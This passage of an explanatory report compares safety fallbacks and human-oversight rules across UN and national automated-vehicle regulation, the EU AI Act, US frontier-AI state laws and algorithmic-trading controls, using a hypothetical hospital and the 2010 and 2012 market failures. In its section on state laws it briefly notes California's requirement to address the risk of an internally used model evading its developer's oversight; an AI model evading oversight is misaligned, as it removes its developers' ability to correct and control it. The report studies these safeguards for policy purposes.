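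1. The car monitors whether the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. At least two separate signs of availability, such as a blink or an input to the controls, must have appeared in the past 30 seconds.
2. When the system cannot continue, it issues a takeover request. After at most four seconds, it escalates the warning.
3. If the driver has not taken over after at least ten seconds, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It may begin sooner after a severe failure.
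4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The driver can override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating, subject to safeguards against an accidental touch of the controls.

A car that waits the full ten seconds and then brakes at the limit needs about 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 525 metres from 130 km/h. The system therefore has to detect well in advance that it is reaching its limits, or slow down while it waits. Ten seconds is long compared with average takeover times, but some drivers would still take longer, so the stopping manoeuvre is needed for them. In the earlier example, where drivers took 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, this would be about one driver in 370.

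### What an inspector can check

An inspector can test much of Regulation 157 by taking measurements on a test track. The inspector ignores the car's takeover request and records when the warning escalates, when the car starts to slow and how hard it brakes. Another inspector should get the same results, and both would fail a car that gave its driver only six seconds to take over.

Under Regulation 185, the same inspector would ask why the manufacturer thinks six seconds is enough. She would read the safety case, check that the tests support it and audit the processes that produced it. The draft also let authorities run their own *confirmatory tests*. Proposed guidance would allow these tests in simulation, and both within and outside the conditions the system was designed for.

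A safety case lets an inspector raise dangers that a fixed test does not cover. A lane-keeping test on a motorway does not show how a vehicle handles traffic lights that have gone out in a city centre, but a safety case for a taxi that drives there must cover reasonably foreseeable situations. But two competent inspectors may disagree about the same safety case. Britain also found, in a paper of September 2026, that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

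The two regulations differ less than this contrast suggests, since a regulator can both ask for a safety case and set a fixed time such as the ten seconds. Regulation 157 also involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to the regulation's provisions on safety management in September 2026.

### China and California

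China is combining the two approaches in a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, due to apply from July 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If a car relies on a person as a fallback, both the standard and the UN text require the car to monitor whether that person can take over. A manufacturer can probably reuse much of its safety case for Regulation 185 in China, but will also have to meet the additional Chinese requirements.

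California's rules of April 2026 concentrate on what happens in the street. The state had seen driverless taxis block fire engines and stop at busy intersections, and its rules give emergency officials specific powers over the fleets:

- The company must answer a call from an emergency official within 30 seconds.
- Officials can declare an *emergency exclusion zone*, for example around a fire. State law gives the company two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area.
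- Emergency crews must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a vehicle that is in the way.
- Remote staff have to meet standards for training and qualifications.

An official can check the first two duties with a watch, as an inspector can with Regulation 157. But these duties apply to the company's service, so a vehicle can meet every technical requirement even if nobody at the company answers the telephone. The UN framework is more general, requiring the vehicle to have ways to detect and respond to emergency officials' instructions. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let a manufacturer rely on remote intervention or allow the official to drive.

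Regulation 157 and California's rules use "override" differently. Under Regulation 157, an override protects the driver, who must be able to take control when the system makes a mistake, while in California it protects everyone outside the vehicle, which may have no driver. A steering wheel serves both purposes, but some driverless vehicles don't have one, so their makers must provide another way for a firefighter to move them.

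### US federal rules and British law

US federal law has no approval procedure for driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and orders or oversees recalls afterwards. A 2021 standing order requires named companies to report certain crashes, and NHTSA has sought to renew its authority to collect the reports.

Most federal activity in 2026 concerned proposals. On 31 July, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. The consultation runs until 31 July 2027 and could last longer. The updated guidance would still be voluntary.

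Consumer Reports asked for crash reports to state whether the vehicle had started a fallback, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether ten crashes are many or few. At present, a regulator could receive a full description of a crash without learning that the car had been waiting for an answer from an overloaded control room.

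Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with who is responsible for a vehicle that has no driver. Its benchmark is similar to that of the UN rules: a careful and competent human driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. Journeys with nobody in charge on board also require a licensed operator, which has a general duty to detect and respond to problems along the way. The operator does not have to watch every vehicle continuously, but it cannot disclaim responsibility for a stranded passenger.

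The act also makes it a crime for companies to give the regulator false safety information or withhold relevant information. Cruise was fined in California for such conduct. Parliament has passed the act, but much of the detail depends on further regulations. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### A citywide loss of power and mobile data

Suppose a city loses power for three hours at six o'clock on a winter evening. Mobile data fails soon afterwards because the masts also need electricity. A company has 400 driverless taxis on the streets, and its control room is in another city and still has power. This is worse than the San Francisco blackout of 2025, when Waymo's cars could still send requests for help.

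Under Regulation 185, whether a taxi may drive through a junction where the traffic lights are out depends on the conditions the company declared the system fit for. If they include such junctions, the taxi must cross safely, as a careful driver would. If not, it must fall back to a mitigated risk condition. The company could hardly call a blackout unforeseeable after the San Francisco blackout, so its safety case should cover one. It is more debatable whether the case must also cover the loss of mobile data at the same time, although a blackout is an obvious cause of both failures.

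Now suppose that the taxis are designed to request confirmation, and all 400 stop because they cannot get it. Each can satisfy the proposed guidance by standing in its lane with the parking brake on. The UN framework also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, but it is written mainly for the individual vehicle. A reviewer who assessed a single car might see only a nuisance and never consider that 400 stationary taxis can paralyse a city.

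California's duties apply to the whole fleet, but most of them need a working connection. If the network failed, a fire chief with a satellite telephone could still reach the control room within 30 seconds and declare an exclusion zone. The company could issue its instruction within two minutes, but the taxis would not receive it. The voice link between a firefighter at the kerb and the remote staff would probably fail too. Only the manual override works without the network, and it is slow. If one firefighter needed five minutes to move a taxi, 20 firefighters would need 100 minutes to move all 400, and they would have other work to do that night.

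| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main duties during the event | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | If the system cannot continue, ask the driver to take over, then stop if nobody does | Whether losing data makes the system ask |
| UN Regulation 185 | In force from late January 2027 at the earliest | Drive safely or fall back; avoid unreasonable disruption; report any failure to reach a mitigated risk condition | Where to stop, how many remote staff to employ and what to do without them |
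| Chinese standard | Due to apply from July 2027 | Duties based on the UN draft, in more detail | Probably the size of its remote staff |
| Californian rules | Adopted | Answer officials within 30 seconds; clear exclusion zones; provide an override | How to reach cars that have no data link |
| US federal rules | Crash reporting in force; new guidance at the consultation stage | Report crashes that meet the criteria | Nearly everything before a crash |
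| British act | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 | A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems | The method, subject to its licence and further regulations |

A lane-keeping car has the simplest fallback because it has a driver. If the car can no longer navigate, it prompts the driver to take over and finish the trip.

Restarting the taxis is another problem. When mobile data returns at nine o'clock, a rule like the European one would require confirmation that the cause of each stop has gone. A taxi might confirm this through its own checks. If 15 remote staff had to do it instead, and each spent two minutes per vehicle, the last taxi would move nearly an hour after the network came back.

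None of these regimes clearly requires the precaution that would help most, a safe default behaviour for a taxi that has lost contact. The taxi could finish crossing any junction it had entered, drive slowly to a legal parking space and stay there with its doors unlocked. Britain's suggested requirement for vehicles that do not receive expected remote support could lead to such a rule. An inspector could then test compliance on a track by disconnecting the taxi's aerial.

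## What do general AI laws require?

The rules for aircraft, reactors and cars each cover one kind of machine, so their writers could work out which failures matter most. A general AI law has to cover both software that sorts job applications and software that guides a surgical robot, so its writers cannot know what a safe stop or a useful backup would be in every case. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law of this kind, therefore describes the qualities a system must have and leaves most of the engineering to companies.

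These requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. Articles 9 (risk management), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (robustness) bind providers, and Article 26 binds deployers.

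### Resilience is compulsory, but a backup is optional

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers may use redundancy, for example a backup or a fail-safe plan, to make a system robust, but the article does not require it. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, likewise gives a mechanism for safely interrupting operation only as an example.

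Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the server running the model fails. A law could require a backup, in this case a second server. An inspector could check for one in minutes, but two servers running the same model would make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's two computers did. The law could instead require an outcome, which is that the hospital keeps ranking patients correctly when the model is unavailable. The hospital could then use a second server, a simpler program or nurses with paper cards, but it would break the law if none of them worked.

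An outcome rule is easiest to enforce when it includes a measure, and Article 15 sets none. The FAA can compare a manufacturer's analysis with a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, whereas Article 15's phrase "as resilient as possible" gives no rate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks.

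Article 9 fills part of this gap with a process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. evaluate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse;
3. add any risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale;
4. adopt measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

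The provider must first remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, so the provider chooses its own, although an authority can challenge it.

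"Foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider cannot test its product as if it would always run alone. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. It may not cover a danger that arises from how one customer has connected several products.

### Tools for the supervisor, and a supervisor to use them

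Article 14 requires providers to make effective human oversight possible, and Article 26 requires deployers to supply the people.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Build oversight measures into the system where feasible, or specify measures for the deployer | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Understanding | Enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Follow the instructions; ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
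| Intervention | Enable them to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system in a safe state | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authority |
| Records | Design the system to log events automatically (under Article 12) | Monitor operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. A stop button satisfies it only if the system halts in a safe state, so the provider must determine what a safe state is. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors the supervisors catch. Making supervisors aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy because the bias is so persistent.

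The Act requires redundancy in one case, the human review of remote biometric identification. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a comparison of four regulatory systems, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) interpret most of Article 26 as duties to take care. On this reading, a hospital must run a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that no patient will be harmed. However, they regard the duty to suspend a risky system as absolute.

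### The postponed timetable and the missing standards

None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them by 12 to 16 months without changing their wording.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage |
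| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other older systems can remain exempt from the rules indefinitely. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so the supplier has a reason to avoid such changes even when they would make the system safer.

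The amending law gives the lateness of *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, as one reason for the delay. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

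The unfinished standards matter most for safeguards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists separate drafts on risk management, on human oversight, and on accuracy and robustness. The risk-management draft had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The paper describes each draft as dependent on others, so the quality-management standard is of limited use by itself. Until the other standards appear, a provider must decide for itself what "as resilient as possible" means for its product.

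### How the Act fits with product law

Many high-risk systems are already subject to product-safety law. For one group, which includes medical devices, both that law and the Act apply, and a single assessment under the product law also covers the Act's technical requirements.

The Act barely applies directly to a second group of products, which includes aircraft and cars. Lawmakers instead write its requirements into each sector's rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, probably including the delivery robot, into this group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the regulation's existing health and safety requirements still apply in full until then, although no harmonised machinery standard on AI is available yet.

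For the first group, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act. It may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers, is not included, so a hospital using medical software would keep those duties even if the software's supplier no longer had to meet some of its own.

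### A hospital with three suppliers

A hypothetical hospital buys three AI products and has its own staff connect them. A triage model ranks emergency patients using readings from bedside monitors, a scheduling agent books scans, and a bed-management system assigns patients to monitored bays.

A man arrives at six in the evening with chest pain. The triage model rates him moderately urgent, and he gets a monitored bay. The agent books him a scan for 6:40 and changes his status to "radiology". The agent uses this status to show that he has a booking, but the bed-management system interprets it as showing that he has left, so it gives his bay to somebody else. The scanner is running two hours late, and he waits in a corridor without a monitor. Without new readings, the triage model doesn't update his ranking. His condition worsens and no alarm sounds, although all three products have worked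 as designed.

Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the triage model may also be a medical device. The scheduling agent is probably not high-risk if it only books scans, but it would be if it allocated work to staff based on their behaviour or personal traits.

The bed-management system is probably not high-risk either, although the case is harder. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health, so it seems to cover this system. But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, or if it helps to run critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the electricity supply. This system stands alone, and the Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include hospital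 bed management.

| Task | Triage supplier | Other two suppliers | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each product | Must test its model before sale | No high-risk duty | No explicit duty |
| Test the combination | Must consider foreseeable interactions that it can address through design or information | No high-risk duty | No explicit duty |
| Supervise | Must make its model possible to oversee | No high-risk duty | Must assign competent people to the triage model |
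| Monitor in use | Must collect data, including on interactions with other AI where relevant | No high-risk duty | Must monitor the triage model and suspend it if it appears to present a risk |

No one is clearly required to test the three products together. The triage supplier could foresee that a hospital would connect its model to a bed-management system, but it could hardly foresee that two other companies would interpret "radiology" differently. The nurse who oversees the triage model sees correct rankings on the screen, but the man in the corridor no longer appears there. After a near miss, the hospital would have to consider suspending the triage model, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly require it to have a plan for ranking patients without one.

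Responsibility would be clearer if the hospital changed what a product was for. If it let the scheduling agent decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the agent would be doing triage, and the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Articles 9, 14 and 15. Under the amended Article 25, the agent's original supplier would have to share its technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. But the supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, which could leave the hospital with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to perform them.

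If the triage supplier sold all three products as one package, it would need a written agreement with the other two companies on the information, technical access and help required to comply. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. If the triage model is a medical device intended for use with other equipment, medical-device law also requires the whole combination to be safe. Neither rule clearly applies when the hospital buys three separate products and connects them itself.

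### Agents with no legal category

The Act does not define an AI agent. Nannini and colleagues point out that the duties it imposes depend on what a system does and whom it affects. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meetings only has to meet transparency rules. They therefore advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

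At the hospital, this inventory would have listed "changes the patient's status" and the systems that read that status, which is where the failure began. The advice is useful whether or not the law classes the agent as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the language model. For example, the hospital's records system could let the agent book a scan but block it from changing a patient's recorded location.

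Nannini and colleagues are most pessimistic about *behavioural drift*, a gradual change in how an agent acts as it accumulates memories and feedback. For example, the scheduling agent might gradually start to mark patients as "radiology" earlier because this has led to fewer complaints about delays, even though no engineer has released a new version. Under the Act, a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment can count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. Nobody can tell whether this has happened if the drift can't be traced. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

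This legal argument dates from April 2026, before the amendments, and no court has tested it. It applies only to changes that cannot be traced. A provider can fix the agent's memory, log every change to it and repeat a standard set of tests each week.

### Do firms know enough to comply?

Reed and colleagues raise a broader objection. Regulation assumes that the firm using a technology knows the risks and can control them. With autonomous AI, they argue, much of that knowledge and control lies with the companies that built and adapted the system. A risk can remain unknown to the user for three reasons:

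- A supplier knows about it but keeps it confidential.
- The supplier does not know that it has created the risk.
- The risk arises only when several companies' products interact in use.

The case of the man in the corridor is an example of the last. Even if each supplier had disclosed everything, nobody would have found the danger without comparing what the suppliers' status codes meant.

Reed and colleagues add that regulation can discourage firms from monitoring their AI closely, because monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a problem when it could otherwise plausibly claim ignorance. They also criticise the Act's detailed procedures because an authority can verify that a firm tested and documented a system without learning whether this made anybody safer.

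Reed and colleagues propose supervising systems while they run instead of mainly reviewing reports afterwards. Reviewers would have real-time access to logs, test results and documentation, clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend the system. Because people could not read so much material, they expect software to do most of the reviewing. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which recommends that the regulator develop its own supervisory AI agents. Such agents could also look for risks that spread between firms.

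This kind of supervision could have helped at the hospital if it had combined the logs of all three products. A simple program could have detected that a patient was waiting for a scan, had no bay and had gone 30 minutes without a new ranking. But AI supervisors may miss the same problems as the systems they monitor, and a fallback must still take over after a suspension order. Reed and colleagues offer legal analysis and do not test their proposal. Microsoft, an AI supplier, funded the work, although extending regulation to suppliers would not obviously serve its interests.

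The amended Article 25 partly answers their objection by requiring some suppliers to share failure modes, but only when someone else becomes the provider. It therefore does not help a hospital that remains only a deployer of three products.

### How many safeguards are enough?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. This criticism fits the four articles on safeguards, since their dates changed but their wording did not. It fits the amendments as a whole less well, because they also changed the treatment of machinery and cut some duplicated duties.

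The proportionality argument is strongest against any rule that would demand every possible safeguard. Suppose each of the hospital's three products can give a patient any of 12 statuses. Testing every status in each product separately takes 36 tests, but testing every combination takes 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12). If each combination took ten minutes to set up and check, the full set would take 288 hours, and the hospital might have to repeat it after every update. Extra safeguards can also do harm. If a second clinician spent three minutes checking the rank of each of 200 emergency patients a day, the checks would take ten clinical hours a day away from treatment.

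Safety engineers often aim for a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. The Act is unclear about whether that is enough. "As resilient as possible" could, if read literally, require every safeguard that exists, but Article 9 allows some remaining risk, and Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". An authority reading the articles together would probably not expect the hospital's suppliers to test all 1,728 combinations.

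The argument does not excuse the hospital's failure, though. Testing only the few dozen combinations in which a patient is waiting would take about a day, and an alarm for any patient who has gone too long without a new ranking would cost little. Both measures are proportionate by almost any standard, but the Act does not clearly make anyone responsible for them.

### The American state laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead apply to companies that develop *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, and put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill many people. They would not apply to the hospital, and would apply to a supplier only if it developed such a model itself.

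| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Backup required? | Human supervisor required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, robustness and oversight | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports | No | No |
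| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No | No |

A framework under these laws is a public document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California requires it to cover the risk that a model the developer uses internally will evade the developer's oversight. This assumes that some oversight exists, but a developer could rely on automatic monitors and describe those. California's law therefore requires developers to explain their safeguards but doesn't specify which ones they must have.

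The states also set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. California generally allows 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The publicity might harm a developer of that size more than the fine.

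The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can find that a company has not done what it promised, but one who only compares the company's conduct with its own framework will not add a safeguard that the framework leaves out.

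## How can regulators contain failures that spread between firms' systems?

The hospital's three suppliers had never tested their products together, and no law clearly required anyone to. Stock markets have had a similar problem for decades. Programs owned by competing firms react to one another within thousandths of a second, and no firm knows what the others' programs will do next. Financial regulators have responded with safeguards in each firm, across the market and in the systems all firms share. Two American failures, in 2010 and 2012, help explain why safeguards at one level are not enough.

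### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In four and a half minutes that afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes, and no economic news explained either movement. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They released their findings in September 2010, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. Their account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index:

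1. At 2:32 pm, on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long, bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another.
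3. The resales counted as trading, so the program sold faster. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, it would sell 1,800. If resales doubled that to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new investor wanted to buy.
4. Buyers disappeared. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.
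5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed.

Many firms' systems had also paused automatically, because prices were moving so fast that the data might have been wrong. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms did it at once, the market lost the buyers it needed, and the separate safeguards caused an interaction failure.

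The five-second pause applied only to futures. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out in testimony that share prices continued to fall steeply after the E-mini had stopped. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, including those of the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. According to CME Group, this did not stop the fall, because orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, cite figures showing that it traded at one cent by 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

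### The dispute about the cause

The CFTC later alleged that *spoofing* by a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Large false sell orders can make other traders believe that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not establish what caused the crash.

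Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Most of his sell orders were far from the current price, so they used every recorded order to test whether an excess of such distant sell orders predicted later price changes. They found little or no relationship. Their simulation instead supports the regulators' explanation that the crash was caused by a very large sale when traders were already nervous.

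Menkveld (2017) adds another cause in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*. Traders called arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and immediately resell it where it is more expensive, which connects a seller in one market to buyers in all the others. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ unusually between markets, which suggests that arbitrage had weakened. The large seller could then reach only local buyers. Menkveld and Bart Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive" in their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*.

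It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund became increasingly late from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned once they could. But the late reports may have been only a symptom of heavy trading, or the pause may have been necessary before anyone could correct them.

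These explanations are partly compatible, since a large sale does more damage when its effects stay in one market. Researchers cannot rerun the day to test each explanation separately, nor can they inspect the firms' programs. The disagreement matters for regulation because a ban on spoofing would not fix a badly designed selling program, and a pause in one market does little if the problem lies in the connections between markets.

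### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, began with a simple mistake in one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer's order, the *parent*, into smaller *child* orders and sent them to the market. Until 2003, Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight left the function on its servers after that. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

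In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server interpreted the flag by its old meaning and kept sending child orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million.

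Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to any control that could block an order. The account ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate of accumulation it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

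Unlike the flash crash, this failure had an obvious remedy. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented it. But the damage reached other firms. In 75 stocks, Knight made more than a fifth of all trades and helped move the price by more than 5 per cent. Some people who traded those stocks paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others gained.

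### Limits inside the firm

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to guard against failures that spread between firms' systems. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied with the rule. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as the first enforcement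 of the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of what the failure had cost, so it probably added little to the firm's motive for avoiding another one.

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), often called RTS 6, lists more of the individual controls. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), adds non-binding guidance. Knight's failure is a good test of these rules, although Knight was not subject to them.

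| EU control | Likely effect on Knight's failure |
|---|---|
| Maximum size for each order | Little, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares |
| Maximum number of messages | Could have stopped the flood, if set low enough |
| Limit on repeated executions, after which the system switches off until a designated person restarts it | Could have stopped each server early |
| Check that child orders do not exceed the parent (ESMA guidance) | Would have stopped each order once it was complete |
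| Alert within five seconds | About 7,400 trades would already have happened |
| Kill function | Would have cancelled waiting orders, but not completed trades |

The *kill function* is a firm's ability to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to trace every order to a particular algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client. ESMA (2017) considers this ability essential when an algorithm malfunctions. But Knight's staff did not know which program was at fault, and a kill function helps little if a firm hesitates for ten minutes before using it. An automatic limit takes effect without staff having to identify the fault first.

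People can also weaken these controls by overriding them. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European regulators reviewed trading firms and found that most had controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA therefore distinguishes *hard blocks*, which traders cannot override on their own, from *soft blocks*, which warn traders but can be dismissed. Firms must have hard blocks, and a limit that the trading desk can lift by itself does not count as one. Traders also must not split a blocked order into smaller ones to avoid the limit.

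Firm-level controls cannot prevent an event like the flash crash, because firms can all sell or stop buying at the same time while each stays within its own limits. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, but it cannot know how many other firms are about to shut down theirs.

### Halts across the market

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, automatic pauses in the trading of a single stock. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) explains that *limit up-limit down* then replaced them. This system prevents trades outside a band around the stock's recent price.

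For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, a 15-second limit state begins. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trading pauses for five minutes if traders have not executed or cancelled the offers at that price by then. Buyers can use the 15 seconds to correct a brief mistake without a full halt.

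All US trading venues must follow the bands, so sellers cannot move to another venue as they did with Accenture. The bands would also have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. They offer less protection against an error like Knight's. Of the 75 stocks that moved by more than 5 per cent, about half moved by less than 10 per cent. The bands also shift with the average price, so a stock can drift a long way in 45 minutes without leaving them.

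Most of the evidence that halts calm markets comes from organizations with a stake in them. CME Group credits its pause with helping the E-mini recover. The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe its price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price movements. Both claims are plausible, because a pause gives people time to check whether a price is a mistake and to place new offers. But prices that have fallen for no good reason may recover anyway, so a recovery after a halt does not prove that the halt caused it.

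Halts can also speed up a fall. If trading is about to stop, traders who want to sell have a reason to do so immediately, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening after the pause. The authorities abandoned the system after four trading days.

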